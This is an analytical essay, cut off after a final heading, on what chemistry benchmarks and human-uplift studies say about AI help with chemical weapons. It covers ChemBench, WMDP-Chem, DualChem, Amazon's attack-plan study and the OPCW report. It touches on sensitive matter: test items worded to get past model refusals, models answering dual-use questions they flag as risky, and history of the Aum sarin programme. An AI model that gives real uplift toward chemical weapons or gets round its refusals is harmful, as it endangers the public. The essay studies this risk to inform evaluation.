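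The same weakness appeared in the ChemO results. The problem worth the most points, 29, is about the shapes of the cages that metal atoms and organic molecules form when they self-assemble. The four unaided models earned between 11.8 and 18.2 points on it. On a 9-point organic chemistry problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned 0.6 points and o3 earned 0.3.

When the two models also got written descriptions of the diagrams, their scores on that organic problem rose to 6.5 and 6.6. Xu and colleagues conclude that image reading was the main bottleneck. The size of the increase supports this, although the descriptions may also have given away some of the reasoning.

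The models of 2026 may still have this weakness. Google's Olympiad result suggests improvement, because the exam includes the same problems, but a model could win gold and still have the weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 29.4 points on ChemO, more than half of them on the cage problem. It could have reached 75 by gaining a few points elsewhere, with its score on the cage problem unchanged. ChemInsight is more direct evidence. The best model it tested, from late 2025, earned only a fifth of the marks for working out a structure from context, so the weakness lasted at least until then.

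Models have also improved at interpreting spectra, though they do much better on simple cases than complicated ones. In 2024, o1-preview struggled to count the signals in an NMR spectrum. By mid-2025, the reasoning models that Runcie and colleagues tested could do the harder, reverse task of proposing a structure from the spectrum. For molecules with up to ten non-hydrogen atoms, they were right 73% to 94% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% for models without reasoning training.

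Larger molecules require two-dimensional NMR, which also shows which atoms are connected or close to one another. A chemist has to fit all of these clues into one structure, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. On a test of 50 such problems, with molecules of up to 30 non-hydrogen atoms, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten, including one with 25 such atoms. o3-mini and GPT-5 each solved three. The Blopig post describes GPT-5's result as much worse than expected and mentions a plan to find out why.

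Runcie and colleagues also simulated the spectra and gave the models each molecule's formula. Real spectra would probably be harder, because real samples contain impurities and their signals overlap. The scores are from 2025 and have no human baseline. They are good evidence that models were unreliable at complicated spectra a year ago, but weak evidence about the newest models, given how quickly scores on simple spectra rose.

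By contrast, models outscored experts for the first time in mid-2025 on the AI Security Institute's questions about photographs. The images show things like glassware set-ups and bacterial colonies in a dish, and the questions copy what a beginner would ask when an experiment looks wrong. Until recently, the models' answers were far worse than the advice of a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory. The Institute has anonymised the three sets of questions, so it is unclear how many are about chemistry. Recognising badly assembled equipment is also a different skill from reading a drawn molecule. Even so, the blanket claim that models can't handle images is out of date.

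### Planning a synthesis

Planning a synthesis means working backwards from a target molecule to simpler materials, usually over several steps. None of the tests in the table focuses on this, so there is no chemists' score to compare with the models' scores. The available figures measure how often a model recovers a reaction that chemists have already recorded.

*Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2025) reviews this work in a version that covers literature up to September 2026. It reports that Chemma, a language model tuned on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions, was tested on a standard set of single reaction steps from patents, and its first choice matched the recorded answer 72.2% of the time. ReactionT5, a specialist model trained on reaction data, scored 71.0% on the same type of task.

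Small failure rates add up over a longer plan. If each step matched the record 72% of the time, and the steps were independent, all five steps of a five-step plan would match with a probability of

0.72⁵ ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

The real success rate could be higher or lower than in this illustration, because a step that differs from the patent may work just as well, and one that matches it may fail when the molecule is slightly different. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat recovery of known reactions as weaker evidence than new experiments. A model may have learned the common reactions of the past but be unable to handle an unfamiliar type of reaction or changed conditions.

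They also warn against crediting the language model with the work of other software. Many systems that plan syntheses use a language model to call a separate planning program, and the resulting plan reflects both. In one study, chemists used Chemma with an optimisation program to find workable conditions for a previously unreported reaction in 15 experiments. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because somebody ran the reaction. But the result came from the model, the optimisation program and the chemists together, and no group of chemists attempted the same problem without the model.

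### Laboratory judgement

In mid-2024, the Institute tested the first model to outscore human experts at written troubleshooting, and by late 2025 every frontier model it tested did so. The Institute puts the best models' lead at almost 90%, but here too that lead is over the biology experts. They averaged 44%, which implies a score of about 84% for the best models. The chemistry experts averaged 38%, and the Institute does not state the models' lead over them.

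Language models mark these answers, and the Institute writes that checking the quality of its automatic markers "remains a significant focus". A marker that checks for particular points could favour a model that lists every possible cause over an expert who names only the most likely one. The expert's short answer may be more useful in the lab, because ruling out each extra possibility takes time and material.

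The Institute also asked models to write full laboratory protocols, including one for a chemistry procedure. It scored each protocol out of ten, with a score below five meaning that something essential was missing. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024. The Institute confirmed some of these in a real laboratory but does not say whether the chemistry protocol was among them. It also cautions that models need far more than knowledge to match the support that PhD researchers give in the laboratory.

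In all of the troubleshooting tests, a person has already noticed a problem and described or photographed it, so the scores don't measure how well an expert or a model would spot the problem.

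## What does a high chemistry score say about chemical weapons risk?

TakeOverBench files ChemBench under the heading "Chemical weapons development". In April 2026 that page showed a best score of 66%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a visitor could easily take the number as a reading of how close AI models are to helping someone build a weapon. To read it that way, one has to accept four claims:

1. The score reflects chemistry knowledge that a person could use.
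2. A would-be attacker lacks that knowledge.
3. The model would supply it to that person.
4. The attacker could manage everything else: getting the materials, producing the chemical, turning it into a weapon and delivering it.

A high chemistry score is only weak evidence that a model would help someone make a chemical weapon. The model's answers might contain only what any competent attacker already knows, or the model might refuse to give them. Even if it answers every question, the person asking may have no way of getting the materials.

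### Does the score reflect usable knowledge?

TakeOverBench defines the ability it aims to track as designing synthesis routes for chemical agents, giving workable instructions for assembling and deploying a weapon, making discoveries that lead to new toxic compounds, and offering expertise that speeds up production. ChemBench is a poor match for that definition because about nine in ten of its questions are multiple choice, which don't require a model to write a plan or a set of instructions.

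The site's maintainers chose ChemBench for practical reasons. They considered WMDP Chemistry, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with weapons, but it showed signs of saturation. ChemSafetyBench is closer to the subject, but it covers outdated models and restricts access to its questions. ChemBench had a public leaderboard, which LabBench lacked.

Even as a measure of chemistry, the 66% is hard to interpret. If all 1,000 of the drug-preference questions count towards it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only guessed on them, it earned about 18 of its 66 points that way. The other questions make up 64% of the test, so its score on those would be

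(0.66 − 0.18) / 0.64 = 0.75, or 75%.

The headline figure may therefore understate how much chemistry the model knows. On the same assumption, more than a third of a "chemical weapons" score depends on preferences among drug candidates.

Other rows in the table make it look odd to treat the scores as measures of weapons ability. Gemma 2 9B, a small model that runs on a good home computer, scored 48%, while GPT-4 scored 41% and DeepSeek R1 scored an implausible 1%. On that reading, Gemma would be more dangerous than GPT-4, and R1 would be the safest model on the list.

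Anthropic's models rose from 47% (Claude 2, July 2023) to 66% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) on the ChemBench leaderboard, which is decent evidence that their broad chemistry knowledge improved over those 19 months. A very low score would also be mildly reassuring, if the answers were marked correctly. But nobody has said what ChemBench score would be worrying, so it's unclear whether a rise from 66% to 80% should change anyone's view of the risk. The leaderboard is also old enough that it probably understates what current models can do.

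The AI Security Institute's troubleshooting results are better evidence that models have usable knowledge, because advice on failed experiments is much closer to what a person in a laboratory needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for the UK government by a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that the best models approach or exceed experts on a range of benchmarks meant to resemble weapons-relevant tasks. The main remaining doubt is whether models read molecular structures correctly, since an untrained user may not notice a mistake.

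### Is knowledge what attackers lack?

The best-documented case of a private group making chemical weapons is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), which reports on the launch of a study of the group. The study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), draws on interviews with former members, some of them on death row.

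The cult also had a biological programme, which failed despite having the same leaders, money and motives as the chemical one. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a summary by Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, describes repeated attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax that apparently harmed nobody. One member is said to have slipped into a fermenting tank and nearly drowned, but shown no signs of illness. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Its head of biology had done doctoral studies in virology but had no practical experience with bacteria.

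The chemical programme had the right specialist in Masami Tsuchiya, the cult's chief scientist. He held a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university, according to a list of the cult's leaders hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Danzig explained at the launch how the two fields differ: biology takes "a hands-on feel", while in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe." According to CNAS, the study also found that the cult could easily buy what it needed on the open market.

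A model with a high ChemBench score would probably have told Tsuchiya little that he didn't know or couldn't look up. The claim that attackers lack chemistry knowledge is therefore mostly false for a group like Aum, though it may well be true of a group without a chemist. If Danzig is right that chemistry depends more on following a recipe than biology does, good written guidance should help more in chemistry. That would make chemical knowledge in a language model a larger concern, at least for people with some training. But his remark applies only to the "appropriately trained", and even the cult's own chemists struggled with large-scale production. In 1994 the cult tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers to get its plant running again.

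Bleek warns against generalising from Aum, a single and unusually strange case. Aum's failures in biology came as much from bungling as from the difficulty of the task, and a more careful group might have done better.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

Many people who doubt that language models add much risk point to tacit knowledge, which a written answer can't fully provide. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the research institute RAND, argues that the need for tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than assumed. The paper is about biological weapons, but its main historical example is chemical.

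Brent and McKelvey use the example of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training. He learned to carry out difficult chemical syntheses from material on the internet, obtained what he needed, and kept notes that were partly a laboratory record and partly a manual for others. Brent and McKelvey judge his work to be more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. They draw a list of "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that someone can put into words, from his notes and from past efforts to document virus work. They argue that if a model can describe each of those elements well, tacit knowledge isn't much protection.

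Brent and McKelvey then held conversations with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They report that the models gave accurate guidance. They were blunter in an earlier version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), where they call it a mistake to assume that biological weapons require tacit knowledge and write that it may already be too late to put better benchmarks in place.

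The Breivik case undermines the idea that only people with laboratory training can do hard chemistry, but it is weaker evidence about AI.

He did it in 2011 with a search engine. The risk from a language model depends on its uplift, or how much it adds to what people can do without it, and his success shows that people could already do more than many thought. A model might have saved him months, or it might have made little difference.

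His case is also a single success, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up or hurt themselves. Looking only at successes makes success seem more likely than it is.

The notes record a good deal of learning by doing. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a largely sympathetic blog post from the University of Virginia, points out the practical constraints he had to work around and the unexpected problems he had to troubleshoot repeatedly. One can read this as evidence that a determined person can acquire tacit knowledge alone, which is different from not needing it. The post also raises the question of whether AI lowers the barrier or "just makes the explicit parts of the workflow look deceptively easy".

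As the post explains, the RAND paper treats tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't easily put into words, so any step a model can explain isn't tacit by that definition. Showing that models can explain many steps therefore doesn't tell us how much of the work consists of steps that nobody can explain. A conversation with a model can't settle that, because somebody would have to follow the advice in the lab to find out.

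Finally, Breivik's success with explosives is little evidence that someone could make and use a toxic chemical weapon. A nerve agent can kill the person making it and has to reach people in a form that harms them.

The older, more sceptical view that information was never the main obstacle was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it is now dated. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to plan a biological attack compared with internet access alone, and that harm requires making, testing and releasing something physical. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more recent study, using biological stand-in tasks, in which models without safeguards gave substantial help.

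Information is still only one part of the chain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also leaves open a disagreement about whether AI mostly makes skilled people faster or turns beginners into capable ones. The Aum and Breivik cases don't resolve it, because Aum had a skilled chemist and Breivik was a beginner.

### Would the model supply the knowledge?

A benchmark measures how well a model answers clear questions, but an attacker would first have to know what to ask. Each ChemBench question contains the relevant facts and has a definite answer, while a beginner with a failed reaction often doesn't know which facts are relevant. Models can also help with this by asking follow-up questions or listing possible causes, but a score on prepared questions doesn't measure that ability.

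Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add filters that check prompts and responses. In 2025, several developers released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards have improved but remain imperfect. ChemBench doesn't measure how well they work, since most of its questions are about ordinary chemistry, which models have no reason to refuse.

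The model with the highest chemistry score doesn't necessarily pose the greatest weapons risk. Llama 3.1 405B, which can be downloaded, came within eight points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ChemBench, and people who download a model can remove many of its safeguards. A slightly less knowledgeable model that answers everything could be more useful to an attacker than a more knowledgeable one that refuses. A table meant to track weapons risk would need to show at least how freely each model answers, which TakeOverBench's table doesn't.

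### Designing a molecule and making it

In a 2022 demonstration that the OPCW's advisers describe, Urbina and colleagues took a drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules and changed it to favour them. Within six hours it had produced about 40,000 molecules, including structures related to known chemical warfare agents.

The model generated the 40,000 molecules, a second piece of software predicted their toxicity, and nobody made them to check. Such predictions come from patterns in known compounds, so they are probably right for some close relatives of known agents and less reliable for anything unusual. People often retell this as AI inventing 40,000 chemical weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, calls the molecules "potentially toxic" but then describes some as more deadly than known chemical weapons. The OPCW working group more carefully describes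 them as "predicted to have very high toxicity".

A molecule designed on a computer is also far from being a weapon. To make it, somebody needs a route from materials they can get, and each reaction on that route has to work in practice. They also have to avoid poisoning themselves, and the product must be pure and stable enough to store. Many computer-designed molecules fail at the first step because nobody can find a practical way to make them.

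It's also unclear why a terrorist would want a new molecule. Aum used sarin, which was decades old. New agents are a more natural concern for the OPCW and its member states, which need to detect chemicals that aren't on any list and might face a government trying to get round those lists. The working group proposes using similar software to identify possible threats before anyone makes them.

I would therefore treat the 2022 result as part of the subject's history. It showed that a drug discovery tool can easily be repurposed to design toxic molecules, and it persuaded many people to take the problem seriously. But it provides almost no evidence about how much a language model with a high chemistry score can help someone in a laboratory.

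### Could the attacker manage the rest?

The remaining steps matter because they multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner has a 20% chance of working out a sound plan, a 10% chance of carrying out the production if the plan is sound, and a 30% chance of delivering the result effectively after that. The chance of succeeding at all three is

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

If a model raises the chance of a sound plan to 80% and changes nothing else, the total becomes

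0.80 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

The attempt still fails more than 97 times out of 100, so sceptics are partly right that production and delivery are the real obstacles. But the risk has quadrupled, and the difficulty of the later steps doesn't change that ratio. For a group with its own chemist, the chance of a sound plan might rise from 90% to 95%, which would raise the overall chance of success only from 2.7% to 2.85%.

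Aum's record suggests that the chance of successful delivery is low. In the biological programme, a member recalled that one pump "spouted like a whale", and badly predicted winds carried material away from its targets. Although the cult had millions of dollars, about two dozen properties in Japan and around 10,000 members there by 1995, its two sarin attacks killed far fewer people than its leaders wanted. Occasional police action also led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times, even though the police pursuit was "remarkably lax", according to the study as CNAS reports it. Materials are probably harder to get today, because the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force two years after the Tokyo attack.

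*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) responds to the objection that materials and equipment are the true bottleneck. The response concerns the biology questions, but most of it also applies to chemistry. It argues that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken the physical obstacles over time, that some knowledge helps people get past those obstacles, and that knowledge of more dangerous agents raises the expected damage even if most attempts fail. The first point is a forecast, which the OPCW's working group has since examined for chemistry.

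The group had 15 members from the OPCW's scientific board, universities and industry. It worked through 2025, heard 26 presentations, and published its report in March 2026. It found that AI planning tools reduce the need for expertise and can shorten the search for a workable route, and that some vendors offer them with little or no check on who uses them.

The group also looked at two kinds of automated laboratory. In a cloud laboratory, the provider's machines carry out experiments that customers specify over the internet. The group cites a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations offering this service. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses each experiment based on the results of the last one. Combined with planning tools, such services could "in principle" let someone design and make a complex molecule without touching the chemicals. Inspectors who monitor purchases of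 chemicals and equipment would then have incomplete information.

That would weaken the physical obstacles considerably, but the group doesn't claim that it has happened. Automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research. In a cloud laboratory, a company also handles the chemicals for the customer, and it can check identities, keep records and refuse a job. No such company oversaw Aum's chemists. Whether these services make misuse easier or harder will depend a good deal on how carefully their operators screen customers.

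### What the OPCW report says about testing AI models

The group's findings on language models are fairly general. It warns that people could use them, along with open-source synthesis tools and automated platforms, to undermine the Convention, either deliberately or through ignorance and too much trust in the output. In its discussion of synthesis and automation, the report cites no ChemBench-style score as evidence of weapons risk. Its conclusions there are expert judgements based on presentations and published research.

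The report's executive summary does not criticise AI developers for relying on biology-based tests, though some commentary credits the report with doing so. When the group discusses testing, it borrows from biology, describing a proposal for "red-flag" tests that check biological design models for abilities that would give significant help with high-consequence misuse. It suggests that similar tests may be relevant for companies selling AI synthesis tools, which are specialised software.

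The group recommends that the OPCW monitor the technology, keep a list of companies that sell planning tools, talk to AI developers, and develop indicators of misuse. None of its 16 recommendations is to test language models for dangerous chemical ability. The group notes that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI but could contribute to certification standards.

### Why the evidence stays indirect

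A study in which volunteers tried to make a chemical weapon with a model's help would answer much of this question, but nobody can run one. It would be dangerous, it might break national security laws or the Chemical Weapons Convention, and publishing the results could help an attacker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers therefore often use harmless substitute tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical. These can show whether a model helps someone through an unfamiliar synthesis, but not whether that person could obtain controlled materials, survive working with a nerve agent or deliver it.

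Governments may know more, but the data is often classified, and developers withhold some results they consider too sensitive. Most evaluations also test one tool at a time, but an attacker could combine a chatbot, a planning program and a search engine. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether existing evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. They add that chemical risk evaluations have received less attention than biological ones, so the uncertainty is probably greater for chemistry.

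## What have tests of hazardous chemistry and of human assistance found?

Models now score far above the cited expert baseline on WMDP-Chem, a set of questions about hazardous chemistry. On a newer test, DualChem, people with chemistry degrees scored about 48% with a model's help and about 32% without it. Amazon asked people with less training to plan a chemical attack, and those with a model did not do materially better than those with a search engine. These tests are more relevant to weapons risk than ChemBench is, but they involved only written answers and plans, and nobody made a chemical.

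### WMDP-Chem

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) came out in March 2024. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, led the work with a group of academics and consultants. Its chemistry part, WMDP-Chem, has 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each, about a tenth of the full set.

*The WMDP Benchmark* starts from a list of what an attacker would have to do: get the materials, make the chemical, purify and check it, move it without detection, and use it. The paper describes questions based on all of these stages, so the test is broader than a chemistry exam and includes subjects a working chemist has little reason to know, such as how transport security operates. The list also covers explosives, which are not chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention unless they serve to release a toxic chemical.

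A public test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker, so the WMDP team wrote questions about subjects close to the dangerous material, without including that material. Two extra experts checked each chemistry and biology question for sensitive information. A WMDP score therefore measures what a model knows about neighbouring subjects, and the reader has to assume that knowledge of the dangerous material goes with it. The team tested that assumption for biology, using 122 questions withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public questions, which is decent evidence for the assumption, but only in biology.

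The team also used WMDP to test "unlearning", a way of removing chosen knowledge from a trained model. Unlearning cut one small model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance. The team didn't try it with chemistry, because it was unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. This suggests that hazardous chemistry is hard to separate from ordinary chemistry.

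WMDP's designers also find a low score easier to interpret than a high one, because a model with the knowledge may still be unable to combine it into the sequence of steps a weapon requires.

The expert baseline that people cite for WMDP-Chem is 43.3%. It appears in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, where every model tested beat it and the best scored 79.4%. It's unclear where the figure comes from, who the experts were, how many took part and what they could look up. After the correction for guessing, 43.3% becomes about 24%, so if the number is right, these experts firmly knew about a quarter of the answers. That is plausible for a test that covers topics from purification to transport security, but it's a weak standard for calling a model "expert".

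The scores below come from that report and from three of the developers' own documents. xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which also covers Grok 4.5. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four models that anyone can download.

| Who took the test | Year of report | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (cited baseline) | 2025 | 43.3% | 24% |
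| Code World Model | 2026 | 64.6% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2026 | 65.9% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2026 | 73.3% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2026 | 76.5% | 69% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 83% | 77% |
| Grok 4.6 | 2026 | 85.3% | 80% |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | 87.3% | 83% |

WMDP-Chem was 16 months old when *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported that every model it covered had passed the baseline. The top scores have barely changed since. Grok 4 scored 83% in August 2025, and its successors are only a few points higher. Grok 4.6 scored two points below Grok 4.5, but on a test of this length that difference, about eight questions, could easily be chance. Some questions may have disputed answers, in which case even a perfect chemist couldn't score 100%.

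WMDP-Chem can still separate weaker models from stronger ones. Scores in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) run from 58.6% to 78.2%, and even the lowest is well above the cited baseline. A low score was the result that WMDP's designers thought they could interpret, and none of these recent models has one. A developer who runs the test now learns that its model knows a lot of relevant chemistry, which the developer could have guessed.

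xAI ran the Grok tests itself, with its usual safeguards off. In the Grok 4 card, xAI writes that a high score means greater capability to enable weapons development but "not necessarily increased risk". A company that sells the model has an obvious interest in that reading, though the designers of WMDP wrote much the same thing.

### DualChem

DualChem tests people as well as models. Scale AI published it in October 2026 under a research agreement with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on molecular design, synthesis procedures, purification, validation and information management. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. CAISSI and other government experts advised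 on the scope and categories.

Unlike WMDP's questions, these are deliberately ambiguous. Each could come from a student with a failed experiment or from someone with worse intentions. Scale tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50%. The best scored about 67%, so models still have room to improve.

In the result that matters most for uplift, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry answered about 32% of the questions correctly without a model and about 48% with a model's help. If this result holds up, it is the clearest published sign that models help trained people with chemistry of this kind.

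Sehwag doesn't report how many people took part, which model they used, or what the people without a model could consult. These details would affect how much the result means. The last omission is the most serious, because a fair measure of uplift needs a comparison group with at least a search engine. Suppose, as an invented example, that a search engine alone would have raised these chemists from 32% to 42%. The model's uplift would then be only 6 of the 16 points, since a would-be attacker could get the other 10 from the internet. If the chemists already had internet access when they scored 32%, the model's uplift is the full 16 points.

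Scale has used the stronger design before. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* found that beginners with models did significantly better than beginners with only the internet. Scale may well have run the same kind of comparison for DualChem.

The number of participants probably matters less. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 points and each group had 20 people, a gap of 16 points would be about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. With five people in each group, it would be about two standard errors, and one or two unusual chemists could account for much of the gap.

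It's also unclear whether the people and the models answered the same questions. At five minutes each, 600 questions would take 50 hours, so the participants probably answered only some of them. If those were representative, people with a model scored about the same as the average model alone and far below the best one. They may have used a middling model and copied its mistakes, or used a strong one and rejected correct answers. In Scale's biology study, models alone often outscored the people using them. An attacker who trusted the model completely might do better on such a test than one who didn't, but following a wrong answer in a laboratory could kill them.

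### Models that see the risk and answer anyway

DualChem also tested whether models notice when a question could serve a harmful purpose. They often did, but usually still gave a substantive answer. Across the models, noticing the risk was only weakly related to refusing to answer.

Sehwag presents this as a failure of safeguards, but it is one only if refusing would have been better, which is far from obvious for questions like these. Each was designed to have a legitimate reading, and a chemistry lecturer who noticed the harmful one would usually still answer. A model that refused every question it recognised as dual-use would be of little use to chemists.

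More worryingly, when Scale asked models to score how serious the dual-use concern was in scenarios that experts had labelled benign or harmful, the scores matched the experts' judgements only weakly and varied a good deal from case to case. A developer can't sensibly tell a model to refuse the worst tenth of such questions if the model can't identify them.

Other tests measure the same behaviour with more openly dangerous requests. ChemSafetyBench has more than 30,000 items on chemical properties, lawful use and synthesis, some worded to get round a model's refusals. Kumar and colleagues call its findings provisional because it hasn't passed peer review. SOSBench covers hazardous requests in several sciences, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses its chemistry questions.

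Scale has a commercial interest in these results, though that doesn't make them wrong. It sells testing to AI companies and governments, and Sehwag's post argues that refusals alone may not be enough and that independent assessments would help procurement teams. CAISSI's involvement is some reassurance about the choice of questions, but Sehwag credits it with advising on scope, not with checking the results.

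### Amazon's study of attack plans

Amazon measured help with a whole plan instead of single questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether an unreleased model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 usable submissions.

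For the chemical part, participants needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have finished a degree in it. Each received a profile of an invented lone attacker with $7,500 to spend, a named chemical agent and a target. They then wrote a plan in the first person that ran from getting materials to avoiding capture. Gupta and colleagues split them into three groups:

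| Group | People (chemical) | First session, six hours | Second session, four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 45 | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised the same plan with the model |
| Control | 47 | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not take part |
| Treatment | 45 | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

This design measures two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the gain from having the model while writing a plan from scratch, measured by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the plans people wrote using a search engine. Revisionist uplift is the gain from using the model to improve an existing plan, measured by comparing the crossover group's second versions with their first.

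At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. The technical experts for the chemical plans had a PhD in the field, were close to finishing one, or had specific weapons expertise. They rated accuracy, completeness and the chance of success at each stage. The operational experts came from fields such as terrorism research, intelligence and policing, and judged the non-scientific parts, including whether the police would stop the plot.

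Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" only if at least one of these measures passes every part of a strict rule:

- The gain must be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction that makes the test harder to pass as the number of comparisons grows.
- It must equal at least 10% of the measure's range, which is one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or ten percentage points on a probability.
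- Both conditions must hold for generative uplift and for revisionist uplift.

The chemical plans did not pass. There was no technical uplift, and the only gain was operational and in revised plans, where it came close to the threshold. Only the radiological plans met the rule. Yet when experts rated the quality of instruction in the model-assisted chemical work, 69% reached expert level or better, against 19% in biology. (The paper describes these percentages as shares of plans in one place and of conversations in another.)

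### Expert-level advice without better plans

The 69% and the finding of no material uplift can both be true. The expert-level rating is a judgement of how good the model's instruction was, with no comparison group, because people with a search engine had no conversation with a model to rate. Material uplift depends on a comparison with those people. A good textbook would also rate as expert-level, and people with a search engine could find textbooks. If chemistry is well covered online, a model can explain it very well and still add little.

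People also have to turn good instruction into a good plan within six hours. Someone with one college course may copy down only half of an excellent explanation, and so write a beginner's plan from the model's expert-level advice.

The difference between 69% and 19% fits Danzig's remark that chemistry is closer to following a recipe, which would make it easier to teach in writing. But separate panels of 12 technical experts judged the chemical and biological work, and the chemists may have been more generous.

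The rule also makes modest gains hard to find. The paper's summary doesn't give the spread of the scores, but an invented example shows the problem. Suppose that accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and that the correction allows for 20 comparisons. The standard error of the difference between the 45 people with the model and the 92 without it is

2.5 × √(1/45 + 1/92) ≈ 0.45 points.

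A true gain of one point, the smallest that counts as material, is then about 2.2 standard errors, but the corrected test requires about 3 for significance. The study would detect a one-point gain about one time in five and a two-point gain about nine times in ten. On these assumptions, Amazon's result is good evidence against a large improvement in chemical plans but weak evidence against a small one.

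Some of the operational gain, perhaps all of it, could come from extra time. The operational experts gave the revised chemical plans an average 28% chance of delivering the weapon, against 17% for plans that people wrote from scratch with the model. The technical experts saw no such difference, at 11% and 12%. The people who revised had ten hours in total, while the others had six. No group spent the extra four hours with only a search engine, and most people improve a draft when they come back to it.

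The model may also have contributed. Gupta and colleagues recommend investigating why it improved existing chemical plans but didn't help people create better plans from scratch, and they give this low to medium priority. That seems reasonable for a gain that missed the threshold, though a group that already has a plan is arguably more dangerous than someone without one.

### What the experts were estimating

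Nobody carried out the plans, or could have, so every probability in the study is an expert's guess about what would happen if somebody tried. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this as the study's most basic limit.

Gupta and colleagues' reliability test, which compares experts' estimates for model-assisted plans with the historical record, shows how rough such estimates can be. In a database of 387 chemical plots, 214 (about 55%) led to the use of an agent, and 11 (about 3%) caused 100 or more casualties. The test used those percentages as thresholds. The experts estimated that the chemical plans had an 11% chance of delivery, far below the first threshold, and an 11% chance of mass casualties, above the second.

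Together, these estimates imply that nearly every successful delivery would hurt at least 100 people. Only 11 of the 214 historical attacks that used an agent (about 5%) hurt that many. The study's scenario involved a crowded public event, which explains part of the difference, but the experts may also have given nearly the same number for both questions. The test also has no control group. Plans from people with only a search engine might have passed the 3% mark too, so passing it doesn't show that the model increased the risk.

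The comparison between groups is more reliable than the probabilities themselves. The experts didn't know which plans had involved a model, so if they were too pessimistic or too optimistic, they probably erred the same way for both groups. That bias would largely cancel out in the difference, which the uplift rule uses.

Amazon develops and sells language models, and the study informed its decisions about releasing one. Amazon therefore had an interest in a finding of no uplift, and its team chose the thresholds together with co-authors from the consultancy Nemesys Insights. But the study also reported a result for radiological weapons that was unfavorable to Amazon. Gupta and colleagues write that Amazon then changed the model's training and improved its filters, and that a retest found the model below the thresholds.

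### Who the two studies tested

DualChem found a sizeable gain and Amazon found none that counted as material. The two studies used different tasks and also tested different people. Everyone in DualChem's human comparison had a bachelor's degree in chemistry, which would have disqualified them from the chemical part of Amazon's study.

Gupta and colleagues excluded trained chemists partly because most companies' safety policies focus on whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. They also argue that trained chemists can already plan an attack without a model, so including them would inflate the measured effect. This second argument is unconvincing, because the control group would also have contained trained chemists.

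But a model could also considerably help people who have some of the necessary skill, such as the Aum chemists who struggled with large-scale production. DualChem suggests that people with degrees do gain something from models, at least on written questions. Neither study measured whether a model helps people with degrees write a better plan, though they may be the group that matters most if some training is an advantage in chemistry.

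### Laboratory trials

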